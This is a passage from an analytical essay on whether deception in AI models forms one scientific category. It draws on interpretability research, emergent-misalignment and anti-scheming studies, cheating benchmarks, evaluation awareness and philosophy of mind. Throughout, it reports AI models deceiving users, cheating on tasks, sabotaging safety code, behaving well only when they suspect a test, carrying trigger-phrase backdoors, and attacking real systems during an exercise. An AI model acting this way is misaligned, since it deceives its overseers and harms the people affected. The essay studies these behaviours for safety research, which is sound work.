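Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that a network generalises to unseen cases because it has learned some structure, and that its internal computations therefore amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call a proposed explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

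The stricter test, which compares intermediate results as well as outputs, improves on comparing outputs alone, because matching outputs reveal little about what produces them. Block's lookup table could give the same answers as a person for an hour. But the stricter test may not always pick out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues' tiny network, for example, contained perfect matches for the intermediate results of two different algorithms.

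Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that models may have memorised some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". They also accept that it may be difficult or impossible to turn a low-level explanation into a higher-level one, just as it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. They say interpretability depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, the weak form of which is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They offer no argument for the conjecture and invite others to prove or refute it. It is false if models rely heavily on concepts that people cannot grasp.

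Even if they are right, there may be no deception feature to find. Anyone can extract a short, complete explanation from the chess program, consisting of the rules, the piece values and the search, but discovered attacks appear nowhere in it. The lookup table also has an accurate step-by-step explanation, but it is as long as the table. For deception, it matters whether the explanation is short enough to use and whether researchers can predict from it when the model will deceive.

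### A different thing to look for

A tacit pattern would not make interpretability useless, but it would often change what researchers should look for. Suppose the trading agent chooses its reply by predicting the results of each option. Admitting to the tip costs it 4 points. A denial costs nothing if the boss believes it, and 20 points if the boss does not. If p is the agent's estimate of the chance that the boss will disbelieve it, the expected cost of a denial is 20p. The agent therefore denies the tip whenever:

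20p < 4, or p < 0.2

This agent has no state that means "deceive". It would use the same estimates and the same comparison to choose an honest reply. But a researcher who found the penalties and the estimate could predict that the agent will lie when p is 0.1 and tell the truth when p is 0.3, and could test the prediction by setting p by hand. They could also predict that raising the penalty for a disbelieved denial from 20 points to 50 would lower the threshold to 0.08, so the agent would lie less often but would still lie whenever p was below 0.08.

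A detector that runs while the agent is working would be harder to build. If it triggered whenever the agent estimated p, it would also trigger during honest conversations, because honest speakers also care whether people believe them. It would have to combine several readings, for example by comparing the agent's record of the tip with what it is about to say. That would require a good understanding of how the agent chooses its replies, and a change in training could make the detector obsolete.

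Real models may have no quantities as tidy as these. In the worst case, nobody could find a description of the computation much shorter than the computation itself. Researchers would then have to run the model in each new situation to see what it does, and they could not rule out deception in situations they had not tried. They could still find and test explicit representations of the facts that the model uses, such as what the boss knows.

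Deceptive models that share no internal state may also share a step that is easier to observe. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that models reliably wrote out their deceptive intentions when deceiving strategically, because the models struggled to carry out complex plans without doing so. A monitor could read that text whatever mechanism had produced it. But Smith and colleagues warned that more capable models might plan without writing anything down, or write in a code the monitor could not read.

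## Whether deceptive behaviour in one setting predicts it in another

People can defend deception as a role or as a real pattern even if deceptive models share no internal state. But both defences require that a model's behaviour in one setting helps predict its behaviour in others, because otherwise the category would support no predictions. Some researchers test this by training a model to behave differently in one setting and looking for changes elsewhere. Others compare a model's behaviour across settings without changing the model.

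### Flawed code and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, some proposed that AI should enslave humans and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

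This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same flawed code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. It therefore seems to have depended on giving flawed code to people who expected good code, which is close to deceiving them.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the trigger was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. The misbehaviour spread from code to politics, but someone who tested the model only without the trigger would have seen almost none of it.

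Later studies found similar effects with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026),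 an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

These results are good evidence that some misbehaviour in one setting predicts misbehaviour in very different ones. But they fit a category wider than deception. Someone who learned that a model had passed off flawed code as good could have predicted that it would lie elsewhere, but could equally well have predicted that it would express admiration for dictators. If the model is acting like a bad character in general, deception may be only one symptom of that.

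### The mechanist's reply

Defenders of premise 2, that a projectible category needs a shared mechanism, can cite these experiments in support. If training on code changes a model's answers about ruling the world, something must connect the two, and the obvious place to look is inside the model.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on different sets of harmful advice. From one copy they computed a "misalignment direction", the difference between its average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from the activations of copies trained on different data also made those copies much less misaligned. In one copy, they confined the training to nine small additions to the network. Six of these contributed to misalignment in general, and two only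 to misalignment on the subject of the training data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that is most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

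In these models the mechanist is largely right. The misbehaviour projected across subjects, and researchers later found a common cause they could manipulate. But this doesn't establish premise 2, because a case with both projection and a shared mechanism cannot show that projection needs the mechanism. Copies of a single model are also especially likely to share a direction.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models from different companies, and the common cause across these models may lie outside the networks. All of them learned from human writing, in which characters who cheat their customers are often villains in other ways too. A mechanist could count this shared source as the mechanism, much as Boyd allowed the cause that holds a kind together to lie outside its members. The mechanist's reply would then be correct but much less useful to interpretability researchers, since knowing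 that the cause is in the training text wouldn't help them decide where to look in a new network. Researchers could also predict broad misbehaviour without knowing the mechanism, because they knew that training on flawed code led to it some months before anyone found the internal direction linked to it.

### Training against covert actions

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The models learned a short set of written principles against such actions and practised reasoning from them in a limited range of situations.

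The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training situations and contained more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. So training on some covert actions lowered the rate of others by about 97%. But Smith and colleagues cite the study as evidence that modern training doesn't reduce scheming to zero.

This result may be weaker evidence that deception is a projectible category than it first appears, because the principles described the category in words. A new employee who reads a rule against misleading customers can apply it to both refunds and safety warnings, even if the temptations to break it in the two cases have nothing in common. The models may likewise have applied a concept they had learned from human writing. If so, the result shows that models can recognise covert actions as a group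 and avoid them, but not that their covert actions had a common source before the training.

The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were more aware of being tested, and more if they were less aware. The researchers could not rule out that greater awareness explained part of the improvement.

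### Cheating in 25 scenarios

Training experiments show the effects of changing a model, whereas an auditor usually wants to know whether a finished model's behaviour in a few tests is typical of it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published relevant data, though on reward hacking rather than deception as such. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents based on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

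Cheating rates varied widely between models, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA notes that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) concludes in its headline that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings.

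An average cannot establish that, but it does limit how concentrated the cheating can be. A model can't cheat in more than 100% of its runs in any scenario, so a high average must come from many scenarios:

| Model | Average cheating rate | Fewest scenarios that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
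| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so its cheating was not confined to one or two tasks. The low averages are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 could have cheated about 4% of the time in every scenario, or nearly always in one and almost never in the others. In the second case, the average would greatly understate how often it cheats for a user whose work resembles that one scenario.

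Researchers could test consistency directly by ranking the 20 models on half of the scenarios and checking whether the ranking holds on the other half. They could also check whether models that cheat more tend to mislead people in other ways. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's sycophancy test and 30.7% on its test for dark patterns (designs that manipulate users). Researchers would need such scores for all 20 models, not just one, to see whether these tendencies are correlated.

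*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more when told not to.

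The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. Someone who had defined the behaviour as "searches the web for the answer" would have overestimated how well the prompt worked. The broader category "gets the answer without solving the task" covers both forms, which is a point in its favour. The shift would be stronger evidence of a strategy if individual models had switched methods when the prompt ruled one out. The overall mix could also have changed because models that searched the web stopped cheating while models that probed the systems continued.

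Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis mentions one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of the difference may come from how hard the auditors looked. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. It also describes an evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. Its record on solvable tasks might not have shown that it would go so far.

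### Reflexes, strategies and performances

To find out whether deception in one setting predicts deception in another, researchers first have to identify it in both. Smith and colleagues adapted a scale from research on animals. It runs from passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, through conditioned deception, a reflex such as an opossum's playing dead, to complex deception, a strategy such as a poker player's bluff. Their machine-learning example of passive deception is an image generator trained until another network cannot tell its pictures from real ones. The generator tricks that network without deciding to. Research on animals also distinguishes innate reflexes from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues merge the two because a language model's training has no clear equivalent of that distinction.

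A record of a model's lies can mislead if it doesn't separate reflexive lies from strategic ones. When a model lies in one test but not in the next, the reason may be only that the cue for a reflexive lie was missing, or that a strategic lie would have brought no advantage there.

Researchers can separate the two by changing one thing at a time. Besides varying what the listener believes, they could make these changes for the Alice model and the trading agent:

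| Change | What a reflex would do | What a strategy would do |
|---|---|---|
| A new cue in the same situation, such as a user called Robert instead of Alice | The falsehood stops | The falsehood continues if it is still useful |
| The lie no longer has a purpose, because company policy now allows trading on tips | The denial continues | The denial stops |
| The usual lie is impossible, because the boss's form requires a source for every trade | The agent repeats the denial or leaves the form blank | The agent invents a plausible source |

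These tests work only if the model treats the new situation as real. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt makes the model a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and knows of an incident there that nobody else has heard about. When the President comes to inspect and asks whether the documents are safe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but also described its rigid posture and professional calm, as a novelist would. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

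When several models were asked whether MASK prompts were likely to occur in real use, most of them found most kinds much less plausible than real customers' prompts. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini very often guessed an AI safety researcher. This doesn't prove that a model regards the scene as fiction while it is answering a MASK prompt, since the questions about plausibility and authorship draw attention to how artificial the scene is.

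Prompts can also change what a model believes, or at least make it act as if its beliefs had changed. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, even with further questions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, although a researcher who compared it with the model's usual answer would label it a lie.

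Some apparent lies are attempts to follow instructions. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer would help with a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then added that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes it unlikely that the wrong letter was meant to mislead the user.

People usually catch liars by comparing what they say with what they do. A model that only converses leaves little to compare, because everything it does is a statement. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict their words. A small example is the trading agent, which makes the trade that a tip recommended and then denies having had the tip.

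A model's behaviour in one run can be a poor guide to its behaviour in the next, even within a single evaluation. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

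Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. Yet it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its answers therefore suggest that it believed the targets were real, although its reasoning suggests otherwise. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that too readily decides that people are not real is dangerous whether or not it is strictly deceiving them.

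### A deceiver that looks honest

Thormann discusses two definitions of deception that are meant to avoid these puzzles by not referring to the deceiver's beliefs. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would think with all the relevant information and enough time to consider it. Leonard Dung says that a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. For Dung, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps explain or predict what it does.

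Thormann's main objection is that both definitions count some honest errors as deception. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John that it is Tuesday. He laughs at her, which she hates, so she shows him the phone and convinces him. She has given John a false belief that serves her goal of not being mocked, but she believed what she said. Thormann makes the same point with a language model that has learned from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks, the model answers that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as proof.

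The objection is fair against anyone who uses these definitions for strategic deception, but Thormann acknowledges that neither philosopher meant them that way. Tarsney's definition covers deceptive statements and Dung's covers a minimal capability. Tarsney also has the practical defence that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous whatever happens inside it.

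Thormann also argues that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty, so a behavioural approach could miss the worst cases. Thormann quotes Adam Jermyn, who wrote in 2022 that once a system is good enough at deceiving, we should stop trusting behavioural experiments "no matter what they show". For example, suppose two trading agents each disclose every tip in 1,000 tests, but one is honest and the other will start lying once it controls enough money. Nobody could tell from their identical records which agent to trust.

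This is a serious problem for testing, but it doesn't refute behavioural definitions. The two agents do behave differently, since one of them will eventually lie. If it never lied in any situation, there would be nothing to fear from it. Someone who sees deception as a real pattern can say that the pattern includes what an agent would do in situations that have not yet come up. That doesn't help an auditor who has to decide before those situations arise. The argument is therefore a good reason to look inside models, but it leaves open whether deception should be defined by what is there.

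Thormann proposes to fill the gap with the role definition described earlier, which requires internal states that track what other agents believe. To use it, researchers would still have to find those states and show that they cause the lie.

### Many contexts before the internals

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend starting from behaviour. Researchers commonly list the features of a mental state such as belief, find an internal representation that has those features, and conclude that the model has the state. Friedman and Duede argue that this procedure often fails to rule out other explanations.

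Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what the lawyer says, and both have to be reasonably consistent, so a probe could easily misclassify one as the other. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the stakes, so observers can tell them apart by varying the evidence and the stakes. This matters for lie detection because a model that merely accepts a claim during a role-play might look internally like one that believes it.

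Friedman and Duede follow an example from neuroscience in observing behaviour first and then looking for the mechanism. Weakly electric fish use an electric field to find objects in the dark, and adjust their signals to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Others later realised, by watching the fish hunt, that broad signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

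For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. The conversation can matter a great deal. Geng and colleagues had models state an opinion, such as on banning single-use plastics, and choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, many of their stated opinions shifted, and their choices shifted too. A test at the start of a conversation may therefore poorly predict what a model will do later in it.

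They also call for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The hypothesis "This agent hides tips from its boss" passes an easy test if the agent denies a tip once. A severe test would check whether the agent still hides the tip when the cue is new and it has to find another way to do so, and whether it is honest when hiding the tip serves no purpose.

Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they welcome the caution this requires. But this is a problem for safety, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model into contexts that nobody has tested. The fish example also suggests a less one-sided conclusion than their title. The researchers learned where to look by watching behaviour, and the filter they found explained when the behaviour would occur. Similarly, broad testing could first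 establish whether the trading agent conceals tips from auditors as well as from its boss, and interpretability researchers could then look for what those cases have in common.

### When a model suspects a test

Varying the context will not help if the model can detect that every context is a test. If a model classifies nearly every context as a likely test, and behaves differently when it does, its evaluations contain very few examples of how it behaves otherwise. This resembles the problem with the mixed test set described earlier, except that here the mix depends on which contexts the model classifies as likely tests.

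Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than the one in the hacking exercise, includes a measure of how often such suspicion matters. The LessWrong author cheema describes it in a November 2026 post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the model's choices changed. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

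Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much can depend on it. They imagine a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, and so inclined to write code with deliberate security holes. A misaligned assistant would do this in 1% of tasks, and an aligned one never would. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the company can be very confident in it, because a misaligned one would almost certainly have failed at least once:

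0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If the assistant acts the same way in tests as in use, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant would always recognise a test and behave well in it, passing leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%.

Now suppose that it recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of the rest. Its chance of failing any one test is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so its chance of passing all 1,000 is:

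0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The chance that the assistant is misaligned then falls only from 50% to 0.61 / (1 + 0.61), or about 38%. This example is pessimistic because it assumes that the assistant recognises nearly every test and never misbehaves when it does. A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test would not cause this problem, and Anthropic tells its models to behave this way.

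A system can behave differently under test without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to eliminate those that copied themselves too quickly, measuring their speed in test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in the tests and quickly everywhere else, although none of them represented what the researchers wanted. Training could likewise leave a model with a reflex to behave well whenever a prompt resembles an evaluation. Its good test record would then be as unrepresentative of its behaviour elsewhere as a schemer's.

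The Mythos incident has led to a dispute of this kind. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a similar exercise, and according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. The behaviour fits both explanations. Interpretability researchers could help decide between them by finding the models' internal representation of being tested, suppressing it and rerunning the exercise. If the models still behaved well, their test record would be a better guide to how they act elsewhere.

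## Belief, memory and the case for dropping disunified categories

The three premises of the argument against deception together entail that deception in AI models is not a scientific category. Eliminativists have drawn similar conclusions about several categories, most famously belief. Their case against belief matters here because strategic deception is an attempt to cause a false belief. If nothing has beliefs, no model or person strategically deceives anyone.

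### Churchland's case against folk psychology

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, called this folk psychology and argued that it is a theory, quite probably a false one. Like physics, it has laws. For example, someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q, barring confusion or distraction. This law relates propositions much as "a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m" relates numbers.

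Churchland made three complaints about folk psychology. It explains little about sleep, mental illness, how someone catches a ball on the run, or how infants learn before they have language. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people now apply it to fewer things. They once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. It also does not fit with the sciences from particle physics to neuroscience, which increasingly fit with one another. He concluded only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

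The first complaint is fairly weak, because folk psychology leaves sleep unexplained but makes no false prediction about it. Churchland also concedes that ordinary people predict one another remarkably well, though he suspects that some of this success comes from applying the theory selectively and forcing the facts to fit. The history of explaining the wind and sea in terms of folk psychology is more awkward for AI safety. People gave up those explanations, and over a long period they mostly had to apply folk psychology to fewer things. Researchers who attribute aims to language models are extending it to something new.

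His best argument parodies the defence that mental states are roles. Some alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. Suppose one of them had defended alchemy against the new chemistry by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. Anything would be in that state if it tended to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in the same state, whatever it was made of. Chemists could then never refute alchemy by studying what metals are made of.

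The parody shows that people can write a role definition for almost any category, so having one is no evidence that the category deserves a place in science. It doesn't show that functional kinds are bad, and Churchland himself says that eliminativism is compatible with the view that minds are essentially functional. Researchers can use Thormann's careful definition of strategic deception to decide what to test, but they need the test results to know whether anything else follows from filling the role.

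### Networks that judged sentences about dogs and fish

Churchland judged folk psychology mostly by its track record. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, instead looked for beliefs inside a neural network. They argued that if networks of a certain sort are the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether that account is right.

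They said that folk psychology requires beliefs to have three features, which they together called propositional modularity. Beliefs are separate, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They have meanings, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator. And each can cause something by itself. For example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he used the first belief, the second or both.

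Ramsey and his co-authors then trained a small network, Network A, to judge ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property:

dogs have fur: 11000011 00001111

cats have fur: 11001100 00001111

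Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training data.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that no particular part of their network stores the information that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fur" activates eight input units, and "Cats have fur" activates six of the same eight. Changing the weights from those six units to remove the information about dogs would probably also affect the network's answers about cats. Because nearly every weight helps to store many sentences, they thought it made no sense to ask whether one stored sentence had caused a particular answer.

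They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. But Ramsey and colleagues thought that such networks, described in terms of units and weights, have no projectible features in common and form only a "chaotically disjunctive set". Kim made the same complaint about jade, and here it applies to the category of people who believe that dogs have fur.

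Critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activation in the four hidden units when the network receives the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that activation patterns are too brief to be beliefs, which last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though you rarely think about it. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all such tendencies, so nobody could say that one was active and another inactive, as we ordinarily would of Clouseau's two beliefs.

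### What localised features add

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a network like theirs might contain a hidden code that kept each proposition separate, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to critics to show that such a code was likely. Interpretability researchers now have evidence of codes like this in some networks.

Information can be spread over every unit and still be separate. Take a network with four hidden units and these two perpendicular directions:

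u = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and v = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

Suppose the network stores the number 3 along u and the number 2 along v. Its activations are then:

3u + 2v = (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5)

Changing the second number from 2 to −2 gives (0.5, 2.5, 0.5, 2.5). All four units have changed, but the number along u is still 3. Inspecting the units one at a time would reveal no pattern, but anyone who knew the directions could edit either number without changing the other.

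Othello-GPT seems to have a code of this general sort. Researchers could read and edit this small model's internal record of the board. In that record, "this square is black" has a meaning, can change while most of the board stays the same, and affects what the model does. Ramsey and colleagues said such networks lack something close to this.

The board state still falls short of a belief in their sense. The model works it out afresh for each game, so it doesn't last as a belief about kangaroos does. This matters less for deception, because the trading agent's denial depends largely on what it registers during the conversation. A more serious gap is that many features seem to represent things or properties, not whole propositions. Features for "boss", "agent" and "told", for example, would not settle who told whom. Williams and colleagues credit Chalmers with the distinction between these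 two kinds of representation, and they call it an open question how models build propositions from simpler parts.

The model also has to use the feature. Early probes could often predict from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and one paper's title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark responded with better datasets and experiments that changed the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for belief that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

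So the claim that trained networks contain nothing separate, meaningful and causal now looks too strong. The conditional survives because it concerns only networks without such states, but it may apply to fewer networks than its authors expected. Still, not everything a model does will necessarily break down into such states, especially if the strong feature hypothesis is false. Researchers can edit Othello-GPT's representation of a square, but nobody has shown that they can edit the trading agent's aim of hiding a tip without changing its other aims.

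### Memory and its several systems

A milder eliminativism is more common in science. Its supporters say that a category's members have too little in common to support general findings, without claiming that the category refers to nothing. Patricia Churchland raised this possibility for memory. She pointed out that nobody knew whether memory was a mixture like jewels, which include diamonds, amber and pearls even though these differ in structure and origin.

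In *Is memory a natural kind?*, Michaelian argues that memory is not a natural kind. Most researchers think the brain has several memory systems. Declarative memory consists of facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and depends on the medial temporal lobe. Nondeclarative memory is a mixed group that includes skills, habits and conditioned reflexes, and depends on various other structures. Nondeclarative memories can form without declarative ones. People with amnesia can learn to blink at a signal that comes before a puff of air, and people can be conditioned to fear something without remembering the events that caused the fear.

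Michaelian's test for whether two systems belong to one kind compares them at Marr's three levels: the information-processing task they perform, the procedure they use, and how it is implemented. They must be significantly similar at every level, but the similarity need not be perfect. Memory for events and memory for facts pass because both make past information available for present use and work in similar ways in the brain. Amnesia also affects them similarly, so findings about one are some guide to the other.

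Michaelian argues that declarative and nondeclarative memory don't form a single kind because they don't perform the same task. If you leave your sweater at home because you remember that it has been warm all week and infer that it is warm today, any explanation of what you did has to mention the stored information. If you blink at a signal because a reflex pathway has changed, the change in the neurons explains the blink, and Michaelian thinks that mentioning stored information adds nothing. Najenson disputes this in *Different Memory Systems are Not Different Memory Kinds*, arguing that nondeclarative memory also stores information and that having several systems doesn't rule out a general kind.

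The Alice model and the trading agent differ in a similar way. If a name triggers a wrong answer, we can explain the answer without mentioning what Alice believes, but to explain a planned denial we have to mention what the boss knows. Michaelian's test would separate these two cases. It would also separate the two imagined deceivers who perform the same task by different procedures, one by keeping a record of what the boss knows and the other by drafting several replies. A functionalist would reject that second result, because requiring a shared procedure amounts to assuming premise 2. Michaelian accepts that one could compare tasks alone and, when unsure whether the levels settle the case of declarative memory, argues instead that declarative memory supports inductions. This suggests that the levels are best used as a guide to where shared generalisations are likely.

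Splitting categories is hard to stop once it has begun. According to some recent theories, a single system both remembers past events and imagines possible ones. Andonovski et al. (2024), in *Eliminating episodic memory*, point out that on some interpretations these theories imply that memory for personal events isn't a real kind either. They urge caution about dropping the idea because courts, personal relationships and research that aims to unify findings about memory all depend on it.

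### Machery on doing without concepts

Psychologists use "concept" for a body of knowledge that comes to mind by default when someone sorts, reasons about or talks about things. Machery argued in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that psychologists should give up the term, and he summarised his reasons a year later in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*.

According to Machery, a typical person has at least three concepts of dogs: a prototype, which holds statistics about what dogs are usually like; a set of exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs such as Fido and Rover; and a theory, which holds causal knowledge, such as why dogs bark. People acquire these in different ways and often use them in different processes. In some experiments on inductive reasoning, people relied on how similar or typical things are, as they would if they were using prototypes or exemplars. When reasoning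 about trees, landscapers, taxonomists and park workers often relied instead on ideas about causal mechanisms.

Prototypes, exemplars and theories share some properties, such as being knowledge stored in long-term memory. Machery replies that psychologists use these properties to pick out concepts, so learning that concepts have them is not a discovery. Putnam made the same point about thirst, and it applies to any supposed finding that deceptive models cause false beliefs.

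Machery also thinks the general term "concept" did some harm. For decades, supporters of prototypes and supporters of exemplars looked for findings that only their own theory could explain. This made sense only if one theory had to account for all concepts. If there are several kinds of concept, many of these findings did not conflict. Deception researchers could make the same mistake by treating a probe's failure on sycophantic lies as evidence against an account of how models hide insider trading.

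Critics accepted much of Machery's evidence but not his proposal to drop the category of concepts. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Doing Without Concepts*, found that his detailed discussion fell far short of supporting so drastic a conclusion. Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, argues that the evidence supports pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of concepts. Pluralists and eliminativists could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the general word "concept" helps or hinders psychologists.

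### Splitting, keeping and abolishing

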